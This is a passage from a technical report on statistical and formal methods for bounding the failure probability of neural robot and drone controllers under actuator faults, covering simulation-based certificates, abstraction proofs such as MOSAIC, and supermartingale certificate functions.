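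The loop could accommodate such faults, because a scenario can include a dead rotor as well as a gust of wind. The result would depend on how often the scenarios include the fault. Suppose that a rotor dies in one scenario in 200, and that the policy crashes in all of those scenarios and no others. The overall failure probability is 0.5%, which satisfies a limit of 1% even though the policy has no fault tolerance. To learn how a policy copes with a dead rotor, engineers should put one in every run. The limit then applies to the failure probability given the fault, and they can account separately for how rarely the fault occurs.

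### The Humanoid that "never falls"

Curcio and colleagues claim that their Humanoid "never falls regardless of its initial state", which is more than their certificate guarantees (see the first section). A policy that falls from five in every thousand initial states would still meet the certificate's 1% limit.

The starting states also come from the simulator's default distribution, so the certificate doesn't cover a start that this distribution cannot produce. It doesn't cover a fall after the last simulated step either.

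In the version without noise, only the start is random. The policy is deterministic, and so is the motion of the body, as Vincent and colleagues point out for their own experiments in the same simulator. Each start therefore leads to a fall every time or never. "Never falls" would mean that no start leads to a fall, and random sampling can't establish that with any number of runs. After a million runs without a fall, the upper limit on the probability of a fall would still be 4.6 in a million at 99% confidence. Proving that no start leads to a fall takes an argument that covers every start, such as a proof by abstraction.

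### More than a thousand runs, and more than one check

According to Curcio and colleagues, a policy is certified after passing "well over 1000" random scenarios in a row. The zero-failure formula requires only 459. Their check is based on a theorem in *Simulation-Based Design of Industry-Size Control Systems With Formal Quality Guarantees* (Leva, 2025), which applies the same combination of search and sampling to industrial controllers. The version they quote states that there is an algorithm that always stops and that, if it returns no counterexample, the failure probability is at most ε with confidence 1 − δ. It does not specify how many runs are needed.

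A likely explanation is that the algorithm was designed to estimate a probability. In a follow-up paper from August 2026, Curcio and colleagues describe the check as sequential sampling, which estimates the violation probability until a stopping rule ends the test. A procedure that must measure any probability generally needs more runs than one that only checks that there are no failures.

The certificate is based on more runs than its 1% limit on the failure rate requires, so the limit could be lower. A thousand runs without a failure support a limit of 0.46% at 99% confidence.

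They also help with a weakness in the SMC-ES loop, which checks one candidate after another and stops at the first that passes, so every bad candidate it checks has its own chance of passing. If each check had a 1% chance of passing a bad policy, 20 checks of bad policies would pass one with a probability of up to 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. Curcio and colleagues use the same δ for every check, and their proof of correctness applies the theorem only to the last one, with no allowance for the earlier checks.

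Correcting for this would take relatively few extra runs. To keep the overall risk at 1% across 20 checks, each check may have only about a 0.05% probability of passing a bad policy, which requires 756 clean runs per check instead of 459. If nobody knows in advance how many checks the loop will need, the program can start with a permitted risk of 0.5% and halve it with each check. Each check then needs 69 more runs than the one before.

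The unexplained extra runs may already be enough. A policy that fails 1% of the time has only a 0.004% chance of completing 1,000 runs without a failure. Even over 200 such checks, the total risk would stay below 1%. So if every check really uses more than 1,000 runs, the certificates are probably sound at the stated level, although the published proof doesn't show it.

### Tuning and testing on the same runs

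SMC-ES draws new scenarios for every check, and the formulas above depend on this. Suppose engineers instead reused one set of 459 test scenarios, trained the policy on each failure, and repeated the test until all 459 runs were clean. This would show that the policy handles those 459 scenarios, but it would put no limit on failures in others. The chance of passing would no longer be (1 − p)^n, because the policy would depend on the test scenarios and the engineers would continue until it passed.

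Choosing the policy with the best test result has a similar effect to training on the test runs. Vincent and colleagues illustrate this with a hundred identical policies, whose test results differ only by luck. Suppose that each policy has a failure probability of 10% and is tested in 50 runs. The chance that at least one of them has no failures is 40%. Taken alone, 50 runs without a failure would support an upper limit of 5.8% on the failure probability with 95% confidence, which is below the true 10%.

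Vincent and colleagues correct for the choice by demanding more confidence from each individual limit. With m candidates, each limit may be wrong with probability at most

1 − (1 − δ)^(1/m),

which is slightly more than δ/m. If all candidates face the same random scenarios, their results are no longer independent, and the permitted risk is exactly δ/m. There is also a simpler way, which is to choose the winner with one set of runs and then test only the winner on a new set. No correction is necessary in that case, provided that the engineers accept the result of the second test.

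When a paper presents a single successful flight, readers can easily overlook how that flight was chosen. Habib and colleagues, for example, picked their hover from about 130,000 training flights.

### Certified regions for a drone

In the follow-up paper, Curcio and colleagues use repeated checks to find how far from its target state a policy can start. They begin with a region of starting states for which a simple linear controller is provably stable in a simplified model. Once a policy passes the check there, with ε = δ = 1%, the program stretches the region a little in one direction, then trains and checks the policy again. If the retrained policy fails, the program restores the previous one and stops stretching in that direction, and it ends when there are no directions left to stretch.

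The final region is 224 times as large as the initial one for a simulated quadcopter and 6.14 times as large for a pole-balancing cart. If these ratios compare volumes, as the paper's formulation suggests, both correspond to an average stretch of 57% per dimension, because the quadcopter's state has twelve dimensions and the cart's has four.

A uniform average over a large region can also hide failures in a smaller region inside it, especially in high dimensions, so a certificate for the large region doesn't automatically carry over to the smaller one. The drone's initial region is 1/224, or 0.45%, of its final region. A policy that failed everywhere in the initial region and nowhere else would have a failure probability of 0.45% over the final region. "At most 1%" would then be true of a drone that can't recover from small disturbances. Such a policy is physically implausible, and Curcio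 and colleagues report a separate clean check for the initial region.

They also measured four policies from conventional reinforcement learning on the drone. Even in the initial region, these violated a safety limit in 5.3%, 8.6%, 14.6% and 47.6% of scenarios. These results show that the policies' true violation rates were above 1%, which the plain rejections in the SMC-ES paper did not show for the policies tested there. The simulated disturbances were again small random errors in observations and commands, with all four rotors working.

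Cao, Curcio and colleagues (2026), in *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control*, applied the same check to very small networks. They compared policies in which the network controls the robot alone with policies in which it only corrects a linear controller. In the quadcopter simulation, 7 of the 10 stand-alone networks and all 10 correcting networks passed. They then flew the best certified policy of each type on a real drone at 50 and 100 commands per second. The stand-alone policy completed the course, but the correcting policy crashed at both rates. They attribute the crashes mainly to the linear controller's poor fit to the real drone.

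The policy type with the better record in the check was the one that crashed. This illustrates an assumption behind every limit in this section, that the simulator produces the same distribution of outcomes as the machine. Only one selected policy of each type was tested at each speed, which is too few to measure crash rates.

### Limits on cost and tail risk

A crash count does not measure how close the other runs came to crashing. A drone that loses 2 metres of height after a fault and one that loses 9 metres both count as successes if they start 10 metres up. Vincent and colleagues therefore extend the method to any numerical measure that a simulator can calculate for a run, such as height lost. Their limits hold for a finite number of runs and are distribution-free, meaning that they do not depend on how the measure is distributed.

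Take the cost that a proportion τ of all runs will not exceed, known in finance as the value at risk. To bound it, engineers run the simulation n times and sort the costs from lowest to highest. The limit is the k-th cost in this list, where k is the smallest number for which

P(at most k − 1 successes in n trials, each with probability τ) ≥ 1 − δ.

For τ = 99% and δ = 1%, the list needs at least 459 entries, and with exactly 459, k is the last entry. So if the largest height loss in 459 simulated flights is 9 metres, then with 99% confidence, at least 99% of flights lose no more than 9 metres. This is the zero-failure test with "loses more than 9 metres" as the failure, except that the 9-metre limit comes from the runs rather than being chosen in advance. With 1,000 runs, the third-largest loss can serve as the limit, which makes the limit less sensitive to a single extreme result.

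The conditional value at risk is the average cost of the worst 1 − τ of runs, so unlike the value at risk, it reflects how bad the remaining 1% of runs are. Samples alone cannot bound this average or the ordinary average, because a very rare event with an enormous cost could raise either to any level without appearing in the sample. Vincent and colleagues therefore require a known maximum cost.

Their limit on the average moves a fraction

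g = √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

of the probability from the cheapest runs to the maximum cost. For example, if a drone starts 50 metres up, it can't lose more than 50 metres. Suppose that all 459 simulated flights lose exactly 5 metres and that δ is 1%. Then g is 0.071, and the limit on the average loss is 0.071 × 50 + 0.929 × 5, or about 8.2 metres. The additional 3.2 metres cover the possibility of severe losses that the sample missed.

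A given fraction of probability counts a hundred times as much in the average cost of the worst 1% of runs as it does in the average over all runs. At 99% confidence, the upper limit on the average for the worst 1% doesn't drop below the known maximum cost until there are at least 23,026 runs, about fifty times as many as are needed to limit the value at risk.

Vincent and colleagues checked their limits using simulated robots with random starting conditions. They calculated each limit from 100 runs, repeated this 1,000 times with new runs, and compared the results with an estimate of the true value from 10,000 simulations. With δ set to 20%, each type of limit was correct at least 80% of the time, as the theory requires. The limits on failure probability and value at risk were close to the true values, while those on the two averages were rather loose. None of the tests involved an actuator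 fault, but the formulas don't depend on what causes the cost. The formulas also apply to repeated trials of a physical robot, as long as conditions stay the same between trials.

### Reaching rare failures

SMC-ES and the two later papers use plain random sampling, which is adequate for a limit of 1%. Establishing a limit of one in a million at 99% confidence would take 4.6 million clean runs. To estimate a small probability p with a relative standard error r, plain sampling needs about 1/(p·r²) runs, which is 100 million for a probability of one in a million and an error of 10%.

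Better stopping rules can reduce the number of runs. Picchiami's *On Optimizing Simulation-Based Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems via Statistical Model Checking* compares two of them on a simulated autopilot for the Apollo lunar module with random sensor faults. Both rules are optimal or nearly optimal in theory, and both aim for a chosen relative error, which ranged from 0.1% to 10% in the tests. Yet one sometimes needed 31.3 million more simulations than the other, and the study found no reliable way to predict which would be faster. The simulations estimated the average pointing error, and every run contributes to that average. To estimate the probability of a failure that occurs in almost no runs, engineers have to change how they choose the scenarios.

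Importance sampling makes faults more common in the simulation than in the fault model and then corrects for it. Each run i has a weight,

w_i = (probability of scenario i under the fault model) / (probability of scenario i under the sampling distribution),

and the estimate of the failure probability is the total weight of the failed runs divided by the number of all runs:

p̂ = (1/n) · Σ F_i · w_i,

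where F_i is 1 if run i fails and 0 otherwise.

The invented drone from the first section, which topples when two commands in a row repeat, shows how this works. In this example, each command now repeats with probability 0.001 and each run has only two steps, so the true failure probability is 0.001², or one in a million. Engineers simulate 10,000 runs with the repeat probability raised to 0.2, and the drone topples in about 400 of them. Each of those runs has a weight of (0.001/0.2)², or 0.000025, so the estimate is 400 × 0.000025/10,000, which is one in a million. The relative standard error is about 5%. Plain sampling would need roughly 400 million runs to match that precision.

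If the sampling distribution can produce every failure that the fault model can, the estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions equals the true probability. A single estimate may still be far off. In the same example, every command that does not repeat multiplies the weight by 0.999/0.8, or about 1.25. Over 200 steps these factors can multiply to more than 10^19. A few extremely rare runs then carry almost all the weight, and a typical batch contains none of them, so its estimate is much too low. Engineers can avoid this by increasing the fault rate only at moments when a fault is dangerous, but they first need to know which moments those are.

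Varying weights also rule out the exact binomial limit, which assumes that every failure counts the same. The two-step example is an exception because all toppling runs have equal weight. In general, engineers need a limit for averages, such as the one from Vincent and colleagues. The largest possible weight then serves as the maximum cost, and the limit is useless if that weight is huge.

Splitting keeps the fault probabilities unchanged and starts extra simulations from states that are closer to failure. Engineers define a series of levels that every failing run must cross, such as tilts of 20, 40 and 60 degrees before a crash. When a run reaches a new level, the program stores its state and starts several copies from it, each with new random faults. The failure probability is the product of the probabilities of getting from one level to the next. If each of four steps has a probability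 of 10%, the failure probability is one in 10,000. A thousand runs per step would then produce about a hundred crossings at each step, while 4,000 plain runs would probably contain no crash.

Splitting is also unbiased if the levels and numbers of copies are fixed in advance. Some versions that choose the levels from the same runs introduce a small bias. The method suits transient faults, which are random at every step, because copies of the same state can have different futures. It works much less well for a rotor that fails at the start. If nothing else in the run is random, all copies repeat the same flight, and the program has to vary the starting conditions instead.

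Adaptive stress testing uses a search algorithm, often based on reinforcement learning, to look for faults and disturbances that make the policy fail. The algorithm is rewarded for causing a failure and penalised for choosing unlikely disturbances, which steers it towards the most probable failures. In a few thousand runs, it can find a dangerous sequence of faults that random sampling might miss in millions, and engineers can use that sequence to retrain the policy. But the share of runs that fail isn't an estimate of the failure probability, because it depends on how well the algorithm searches.

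A failure found in this way can at most give a lower limit on the failure probability. If the search shows that the invented drone topples when the first two commands repeat, that probability is at least one in a million. The true value over 200 steps is about 200 times higher, because any later pair of commands could also repeat. A search that finds no failure gives no upper limit, because it may have missed one.

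## How can a proof bound the failure probability of a neural controller?

A proof has to cover a whole region of starting states at once, not just the single one that a simulated run checks. The verified bounds for the pendulum and the pole-balancing cart in the first section come from an early algorithm for such proofs, which Bacci and Parker call MOSAIC (Model Safe Intelligent Control).

### Policy, plant and faults

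MOSAIC takes three inputs:

- The policy π gives one command π(s) for each state s. It has to choose from a finite list, such as "push left" and "push right", and it may use only the current state, with no memory and no random choices.
- The plant model E gives the state E(s, a) that follows one step after the machine carries out command a in state s. It contains no randomness.
- The fault model f gives, for each command a, the sequences of commands that the actuator may carry out in that step, each with its probability.

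Let f(a)(w) be the probability that the actuator outputs the sequence w when given command a. If the actuator sometimes loses commands, w is empty with probability p and a otherwise. If it sometimes repeats them, w is aa with probability p and a otherwise. The plant model runs the whole sequence in one step, so E(s, aa) is the state reached from s by applying a twice.

With these inputs, the recursion from the first section becomes, for a safe state s with steps left,

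p_k(s) = Σ f(π(s))(w) · p_{k−1}(E(s, w)),

where the sum runs over the possible sequences w.

For a single starting state, a computer can calculate the failure probability exactly. If every command runs either once or twice, seven steps allow 2⁷ = 128 different fault histories. The program simulates all of them and adds up the probabilities of those that reach an unsafe state. It can't repeat this for every starting state in a region.

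The fault model has no record of earlier steps, so it suits transient faults. An engineer could also represent a motor that dies and stays dead by adding a command, "break", that the policy never chooses. The fault model would insert this command with a small probability, and the plant model would respond by setting an extra state variable to "dead". Bacci and Parker didn't try this.

### From infinitely many states to boxes

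A box is a range for each state variable, for example an angle between 0.1 and 0.2 radians and a rate of rotation between −0.5 and 0 radians per second. MOSAIC covers the starting region with boxes and processes each one as follows:

1. Split the box until the network picks the same command throughout each part.
2. For each part and each sequence that the fault model allows, compute a new box that contains every state the machine could reach.
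3. Store the new box, along with the probability of the sequence that leads to it.
4. Repeat from step 1 with the new boxes until the horizon, but go no further from a box that overlaps the unsafe region.

Step 1 requires a statement about the network that holds for every state in a box. The network gives each command a score, and the policy chooses the command with the highest score. For a given command a, MOSAIC adds a final layer whose output is negative where a has the highest score and positive where another command does. It then computes lower and upper limits on that output over the box. If both limits are negative, the policy chooses a everywhere in the box, and if both are positive, it never chooses a there. If zero lies between the limits, MOSAIC cuts the box in half across its longest side and repeats the calculation on each half.

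The simplest way to get such limits is to pass ranges through the network layer by layer. The units in these networks compute ReLU(x) = max(x, 0). Suppose the final output is ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x) + 0.1 and x lies between 0 and 1. The true output is x + 0.1, which is always positive. But a program that treats the two ReLU terms separately gets a range of 0 to 2 for the first and 0 to 1 for the second. Its limits on the output are therefore −0.9 and 2.1, which don't show whether the output is always positive. If the program splits the range of x in half, the limits for the upper half are 0.1 and 1.6, so the output must be positive there. Further splits prove the same for the lower half.

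MOSAIC uses a more precise method that keeps some of the connection between units. If a unit's input x lies between limits l < 0 and u > 0, the method bounds its output y with three linear inequalities: y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l). Tighter limits reduce the number of cuts the method needs.

However long the program keeps cutting, some small boxes will still straddle the border between "left" and "right", because that border usually runs at an angle to the sides of the boxes. Bacci and Parker stop cutting at a set precision but don't explain how they handle the boxes that remain. The proof holds only if the program allows for every command the policy might choose in those boxes.

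Step 2 uses interval arithmetic. If the angle is between 0.1 and 0.2 and changes by between −0.025 and 0 in one step, the new angle is between 0.075 and 0.2. Bacci and Parker describe the calculation as moving the corners of the box, but that is safe only for functions that steadily rise or fall. For angles between −0.1 and 0.1 radians, the cosine is 0.995 at both ends and 1 in the middle, so calculating only the ends would miss the maximum. Proper interval arithmetic includes such peaks in the range.

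The finished structure is a Markov decision process, a model in which each step consists of a choice followed by a random outcome. Usually the choice belongs to someone who wants a good result. Here it stands for not knowing where in the box the real state lies, and the program always assumes the worst. Let V_k(B) be the highest failure probability from box B within k steps. Then

V_k(B) = max over parts j of Σ f(a_j)(w) · V_{k−1}(B_{j,w}),

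where a_j is the command that the policy picks in part j, and B_{j,w} is the box that the machine reaches from there after sequence w. A box that contains any unsafe state has the value 1. Any other box with no steps left has the value 0.

### Why the bound covers every state in a box

The proof is by induction on the number of steps left. With no steps left, the claim holds because a box containing even one unsafe state has a value of 1.

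Now suppose that the bounds are correct for k − 1 steps, and take any state s in box B. It lies in some part j, where the policy picks a_j, so the fault model allows the same sequences, with the same probabilities, from every state in that part. After sequence w, the machine is somewhere in B_{j,w}, and its failure probability from there is at most V_{k−1}(B_{j,w}). p_k(s) is the average of these failure probabilities, weighted by the probabilities of the sequences, so it is at most the sum for part j. V_k(B) is the largest such sum, so p_k(s) is at most V_k(B).

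The boxes also include states that the machine could never reach, and these accumulate quickly. For example, the position and velocity of a weight on a spring, in suitable units, move together around a circle. If they turn by 45 degrees per step, a square of states becomes a diamond, and the smallest upright box around that diamond has twice its area. Each further step doubles the area again. After seven steps, the box is 128 times as large as the set of states the weight can be in, and if any part of the box overlaps the unsafe region, the program has to count a failure.

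Refinement reduces this excess. MOSAIC splits the starting boxes whose bounds are above the level that the engineer considers safe and recalculates the bounds for the smaller boxes. Every intermediate bound is valid, so the engineer can stop at any time. The boxes with bounds below the safe level form a region in which every start is provably acceptable, though the region may leave out some acceptable starts.

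### Seven steps of a pendulum and a cart-pole

Bacci and Parker trained one network for the pendulum and another for the cart-pole (a pole on a cart), each with three layers of 64 units. Training already included the repeated commands, which occurred with probability 0.2. They then ran MOSAIC on an ordinary four-core computer.

| | Pendulum | Cart-pole |
|---|---|---|
| State variables | 2 | 4 |
| Horizon | 7 steps | 7 steps |
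| Abstract states (boxes) | about 160,000, then 225,000 after 50 refinements | up to about 75,000 |
| Run time | about 50 minutes | about 30 minutes |
| Horizon in seconds, no repeats | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| Horizon in seconds, every command repeated | 0.70 | 0.28 |

The times in seconds assume steps of 0.05 seconds for the pendulum and 0.02 seconds for the cart-pole. These are the defaults in OpenAI Gym, the public collection that both benchmarks come from, but Bacci and Parker modified the benchmarks and don't give their step length. A repeated command moves the plant twice but still counts as one step, so the horizon covers a varying amount of motion.

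At least one command repeats within seven steps, or about a third of a second, in 79% of cases. The pendulum also counts as failed once it leans too far to recover, which may happen well before it falls.

For part of the pendulum's starting region, the bound on the failure probability is zero, which means that no combination of single and double commands leads to an unsafe state within seven steps. This holds however often commands repeat, so for these starts the guarantee doesn't depend on whether the assumed probability of 0.2 matches real hardware.

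Bounds between zero and one are harder to interpret. In his thesis, *Formal Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Bacci (2021) reports that most of the cart-pole's starting region has a bound near zero, with a few areas as high as 0.33. The higher bounds may come from a weakness in the policy or just from loose boxes. MOSAIC does not compute a lower bound, which could distinguish the two causes, and Bacci and Parker list this as future work. An engineer could investigate by running all 128 fault histories from a few starts in such an area.

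According to the thesis, the algorithm stopped at seven steps because the number of abstract states grew exponentially and longer horizons ran out of time. Checking individual states was also slow. When Bacci enumerated them to three decimal places, going beyond six steps took more than five hours, and the enumeration would have proved nothing about the states in between.

### Policies that choose at random

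Many reinforcement learning algorithms produce a policy that assigns a probability to each command and samples one accordingly. MOSAIC can't handle such policies because the probabilities may differ slightly between neighbouring states, so no amount of splitting would produce a part in which every state has the same probabilities. Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, solve this by giving each transition a range of probabilities instead of a single one. The resulting model is an interval Markov decision process.

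To find the ranges, the program first computes exact limits on the network's score for each command within a region. It uses mixed-integer linear programming, an optimisation method in which a yes-or-no variable records whether each ReLU unit is on or off. The policy converts scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each command's score and divides the result by the sum of these terms for all commands.

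Suppose the score for "left" lies between 1 and 2 and the score for "right" between 0 and 1. "Left" is most likely when its score is 2 and the other is 0, which gives e²/(e² + 1), or 88%. It is least likely when both scores are 1, which gives 50%. Now suppose the failure bound is 0.1 after "left" and 0.3 after "right". The program uses the worst combination of probabilities that adds up to 100%, which is 50% for each action, and computes an overall failure bound of 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.2.

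The paper's printed formula for the upper limit uses 1 minus the lowest score of each competing command, where it should use the lowest score itself. With two commands that both score exactly 0, the true probability is 50%, but the printed formula gives an "upper limit" of 27%. This is probably a misprint, but if the program contained the same error, the published bounds would not be proved. The written proof also wrongly sets every probability to its upper limit at once, which in the earlier example would be 88% and 50%. This error is harmless because the true probabilities lie within the ranges and the worst case already covers them.

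The program splits a region until no command's probability varies by more than a threshold φ within any piece. To decide where to cut, it samples 1,000 states in the region and looks for the line that best separates high probabilities from low ones. The samples only guide the splitting; the final probability ranges come from the optimisation, so the result is a verified bound rather than a statistical certificate.

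The 2022 method also replaces boxes with polyhedra, whose sides may slant. In two dimensions, for example, an octagon has diagonal sides as well as upright ones. These diagonal sides fit the diamond in the swinging-weight example exactly, so turning by 45 degrees adds no unreachable states.

Bacci and Parker compared the shapes on three tasks: keeping a ball bouncing, following another car without hitting it, and balancing a pendulum. They also tested a shortcut in which the program reuses an earlier region whenever a new one lies entirely inside it. These are some of the results:

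| Task | Steps | Shape | φ | Shortcut | Bound | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, large starting region | 20 | boxes | 0.1 | yes | 0.63 | 30 |
| Ball, large starting region | 20 | boxes | 0.1 | no | 0.006 | 91 |
| Ball, large starting region | 20 | octagons | 0.1 | yes | 0 | 33 |
| Car following | 7 | boxes | 0.5 | yes | 0.62 | 29 |
| Car following | 7 | octagons | 0.5 | yes | 0.12 | 30 |
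| Car following | 7 | octagons | 0.33 | no | 0.031 | 152 |
| Car following | 7 | tailored polyhedra | 0.33 | no | 0.038 | 113 |
| Pendulum | 6 | boxes | 0.5 | no | 0.057 | 69 |

The octagons prove that the ball policy never fails within the horizon, even though another bound on its failure probability is 0.63. The bounds for car following differ by a factor of 20. All of these bounds are valid, so the lowest is the one to use, and a high bound alone is not evidence against a policy. Polyhedra with sides tailored to the policy gave no tighter bounds than octagons. With the shortcut switched on and φ at 0.33, they gave a much higher bound, 0.47 compared with 0.078 for octagons.

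The car-following bound also depends heavily on the horizon. The lead car drives at 28 metres per second, and the following car may start only 3 metres behind it at 32 metres per second. Even braking at its maximum of 1 metre per second squared, the following car hits the lead car after about 0.84 seconds. The bound of 0.031 covers this start, so the seven steps must end before the collision. A slightly longer horizon would raise the worst-case failure probability to 1, whatever the policy does.

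None of these experiments includes an actuator fault, and all the randomness comes from the policy's choices. Bacci and Parker write that the fault models from 2020 would be easy to add, and the mathematics supports this, since a fault only adds possible successors to each region. Adding faults would also increase the run time, and the pendulum already approached or exceeded the three-hour limit in most settings they tried.

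### What makes the proof expensive

The number of boxes needed to cover the state space grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With ten intervals per variable, a full grid has 100 boxes for the pendulum, 10,000 for the cart-pole and a trillion for a quadcopter with twelve state variables. Halving the boxes' width in every dimension multiplies these counts by 4, 16 and 4,096 respectively.

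MOSAIC avoids part of this computation because it builds only the boxes that the machine can reach from the starting region. The cart-pole needed fewer than half as many abstract states as the pendulum despite having twice as many variables. The number of states also depends on how fast the machine moves and how often the policy changes its command. The advantage shrinks with a larger starting region or a longer horizon, because the machine can then reach more of the space.

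A longer horizon takes more computation because every box has several successors. With repeated commands, each box has at least two, and more if the policy's decision border runs through it. If the pendulum's 160,000 abstract states only doubled with each further step, a horizon of 20 steps would need 1.3 billion. Reusing earlier regions can slow this growth considerably, and it allowed the bouncing ball analysis to reach 20 steps with fewer than 8,000 abstract states. Reuse can even stop the growth if every new region lies inside the ones already explored. Later steps then reach no new states, so a proof that the machine never fails holds for all time. Bacci's thesis includes a method of this kind for policies without random faults.

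A longer horizon also loosens the bound, because each step adds unreachable states to those from the step before. Badings, Jansen and colleagues (2023) avoid this in *Correct-by-Construction Control for Stochastic and Uncertain Dynamical Models via Formal Abstractions* by working backwards. They pick a target point and find the regions from which the controller can steer the machine exactly to that point, apart from random noise. The outcome then has the same distribution wherever in the region the machine starts, so no error accumulates. The controller must be free to choose the right command for each state, so the method works for designing a new controller but not for an existing neural policy, which already fixes every command.

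Network size affects how long each box takes to analyse. A ReLU unit is either on or off, so MOSAIC's networks with 192 units have up to 2¹⁹² combinations. Within a small box most units can't switch, which leaves far fewer combinations to consider. In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, however, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) point out that the time for an exact answer grows exponentially with the number of units in the worst case. In one of their comparisons, finding the exact set of inputs that lead an aircraft collision-avoidance network to give an unsafe command took 6,352 seconds, or about an hour and three quarters. An approximate method found 90.8% of that set, with no false entries, in 12.8 seconds. Both times are for analysing a single decision, without modelling the aircraft's motion.

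### The scale of proofs in 2026

According to a survey by Marzari and colleagues, analysing single decisions is now the most mature part of the field, with standard formats, competitions and several strong programs. Verifying the closed loop, in which each command changes the state that the policy receives next, is still the bottleneck. Only three of the methods in the survey's overview cover more than one step, and two of those give probabilistic guarantees. The survey doesn't give the size of the largest closed loop verified so far, and there are no standard benchmarks from which to derive it.

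Most recent work that reports model sizes designs new controllers instead of checking existing networks. *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions* (Badings, Romao and colleagues, 2023) handles models with hundreds of millions of transitions, including a drone with six state variables. The method uses linear plant models and estimates the transition probabilities from samples of the noise.

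*Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues, 2026) reduces the memory an abstraction needs. An ordinary abstraction stores the probability of moving from each box to each other box. With κ intervals for each of n variables, this takes up to κ²ⁿ entries per command. The factored version stores a separate range of probabilities for each variable's next value, which takes only n·κⁿ⁺¹ entries. For a robot with 50 intervals in each of three variables, these counts imply a reduction by a factor of 833. The measured reduction was a factor of 15, because both versions leave out impossible transitions. For the largest system tested, a robot with four state variables, storage fell from about 80 gigabytes to 3.4.

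Actuator faults would undermine this saving. The factored version assumes that chance affects each variable independently, but a repeated command changes the angle and the rate of rotation together. Engineers would have to store the transitions for each fault separately and then combine them.

Nazeri and colleagues also don't provide a verified bound in MOSAIC's sense, because they treat the plant model as unknown and estimate every transition from data. They claim 95% confidence for the whole abstraction. The pendulum alone has 40,000 boxes and three possible commands, so taking 1,000 to 25,000 samples for each combination requires between 120 million and 3 billion in total.

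| Work | Controller | State variables | Reported size | Use of samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacci and Parker, 2020 | given neural policy, repeated commands | 2 and 4 | 225,000 abstract states, 7 steps | none |
| Bacci and Parker, 2022 | given neural policy, random choices, no faults | 2 and 4 | about 24,000 abstract states, up to 20 steps | to choose where to split |
| Badings and colleagues, 2023 | newly designed, linear plant | 6 for the drone | hundreds of millions of transitions | to estimate probabilities |
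| Nazeri and colleagues, 2026 | newly designed, unknown plant | 2 to 4 | 3.4 gigabytes factored, 80 unfactored | to estimate probabilities |

By these figures, abstraction has gone from handling four state variables to six since 2020, and only by giving up the neural policy and the nonlinear plant and by relying on samples. Certificate functions, which replace the boxes with a single formula over the whole state space, are one attempt to handle larger systems such as a quadcopter, which has twelve state variables.

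Many of the fault-tolerant policies described earlier, including those for Kyon and the floating robot, are also harder to verify because they use past readings as well as current ones. In a proof, everything the policy remembers counts as part of the state, so a pendulum policy that used the last three states would have six variables instead of two. Marzari and colleagues add that an abstraction of such a policy tends to include memories that no real history could produce, which loosens the bound further.

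Commands cause a similar problem because MOSAIC needs a finite list of them. The lists in its benchmarks have only a few entries, whereas a quadcopter policy sets four rotor speeds that can each take any value in a range. Allowing just ten speeds per rotor would give 10,000 commands, and the program would have to work out which parts of each box lead the policy to choose each one.

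## Can certificate functions cover lasting faults and larger systems?

Abstraction stopped at seven steps for the cart-pole, because every further step added more boxes. A certificate function avoids this growth by replacing the boxes with one function V, which gives every state a number, low where the machine is safe and high where it is close to failing. For a given policy, plant model and fault model, the failure probability is at most q if V has four properties:

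1. V(x) is at least 0 for every state x.
2. V(x) is at most 1 for every starting state.
3. V(x) is at least 1/q for every unsafe state.
4. From any state where V is below 1/q, the expected value of V after the next step is no higher than V(x).

Researchers call V a supermartingale certificate because a supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected value never rises. If V concerns only safety, and not whether the machine reaches a goal, they also call it a stochastic barrier function.

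### From expected values to a failure probability

The bound follows from Ville's inequality. If a non-negative supermartingale starts at V(x₀), the probability that it ever reaches a level λ is at most V(x₀)/λ. If we stop each run when V first reaches λ and hold its value fixed from then on, the expected value still can't rise above V(x₀). If r is the probability that a run reaches λ, the runs that reach it contribute at least r·λ to the expected value and the others contribute at least zero, so r·λ ≤ V(x₀).

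Setting λ = 1/q and V(x₀) ≤ 1 gives r ≤ q. V has reached 1/q in every run that ends in an unsafe state, so the failure probability is at most q for any number of steps.

An invented drone shows the calculation. Suppose that in each step its tilt falls by 10 degrees with probability 2/3 and grows by 10 degrees with probability 1/3. It has recovered at 0 degrees and crashes at 80. Let k be the tilt in tens of degrees and V = 2^k − 1. The expected value after one step is

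1/3 · (2^(k+1) − 1) + 2/3 · (2^(k−1) − 1) = 2^k − 1,

which is exactly the old value. A drone that starts at 10 degrees has V = 1, and V is 255 at the crash, so the failure probability is at most 1/255, or 0.4%. Here the bound is also the true value. The function V = 2^(k−1) is valid too but gives 1/128, twice as much, so a loose bound may reflect a poor choice of V and not a poor policy.

The drone in this example stops being at risk once it has recovered, but many machines remain at risk for as long as they run. The drone from the first section that topples when two commands in a row repeat will topple sooner or later, so no V can give it a bound below 100% for unlimited time. Engineers can instead fix a horizon of N steps and let the expected value of V rise by up to c per step. The same argument then gives a bound of q·(1 + cN). With q = 0.1%, c = 0.0001 and one minute of flight at 200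 steps a second, the bound is 0.22%. *Safety Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Lavaei, Soudjani and Frazzoli, 2022) derives finite-horizon bounds for machines whose state can also jump at random moments.

### Training a certificate and checking it

Nobody can usually write down V for a neural policy by hand. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, train a second network to serve as V. Their certificate also proves that the machine reaches a target region, so outside the target the expected value has to fall by some fixed amount at every step. The method is a loop:

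1. Train a policy with ordinary reinforcement learning.
2. Train V on a set of states, with penalties wherever it breaks one of the required properties.
3. Check the properties over the whole region of states.
4. If the check fails, add the offending states to the training set, train both networks further, refine the grid and check again.

The check in step 3 has to cover infinitely many states, and it does so with a grid and a limit on how fast each function can change. A Lipschitz constant L means that moving the input by a distance τ moves the output by at most L·τ. Every state lies within τ of some grid point. Between that state and the grid point, V differs by at most L_V·τ, and the value of V one step later differs by at most L_V·L_f·(L_π + 1)·τ, where L_f and L_π are the constants of the plant model and the policy. If the expected value falls at every grid point by more than

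τ · L_V · (L_f · (L_π + 1) + 1),

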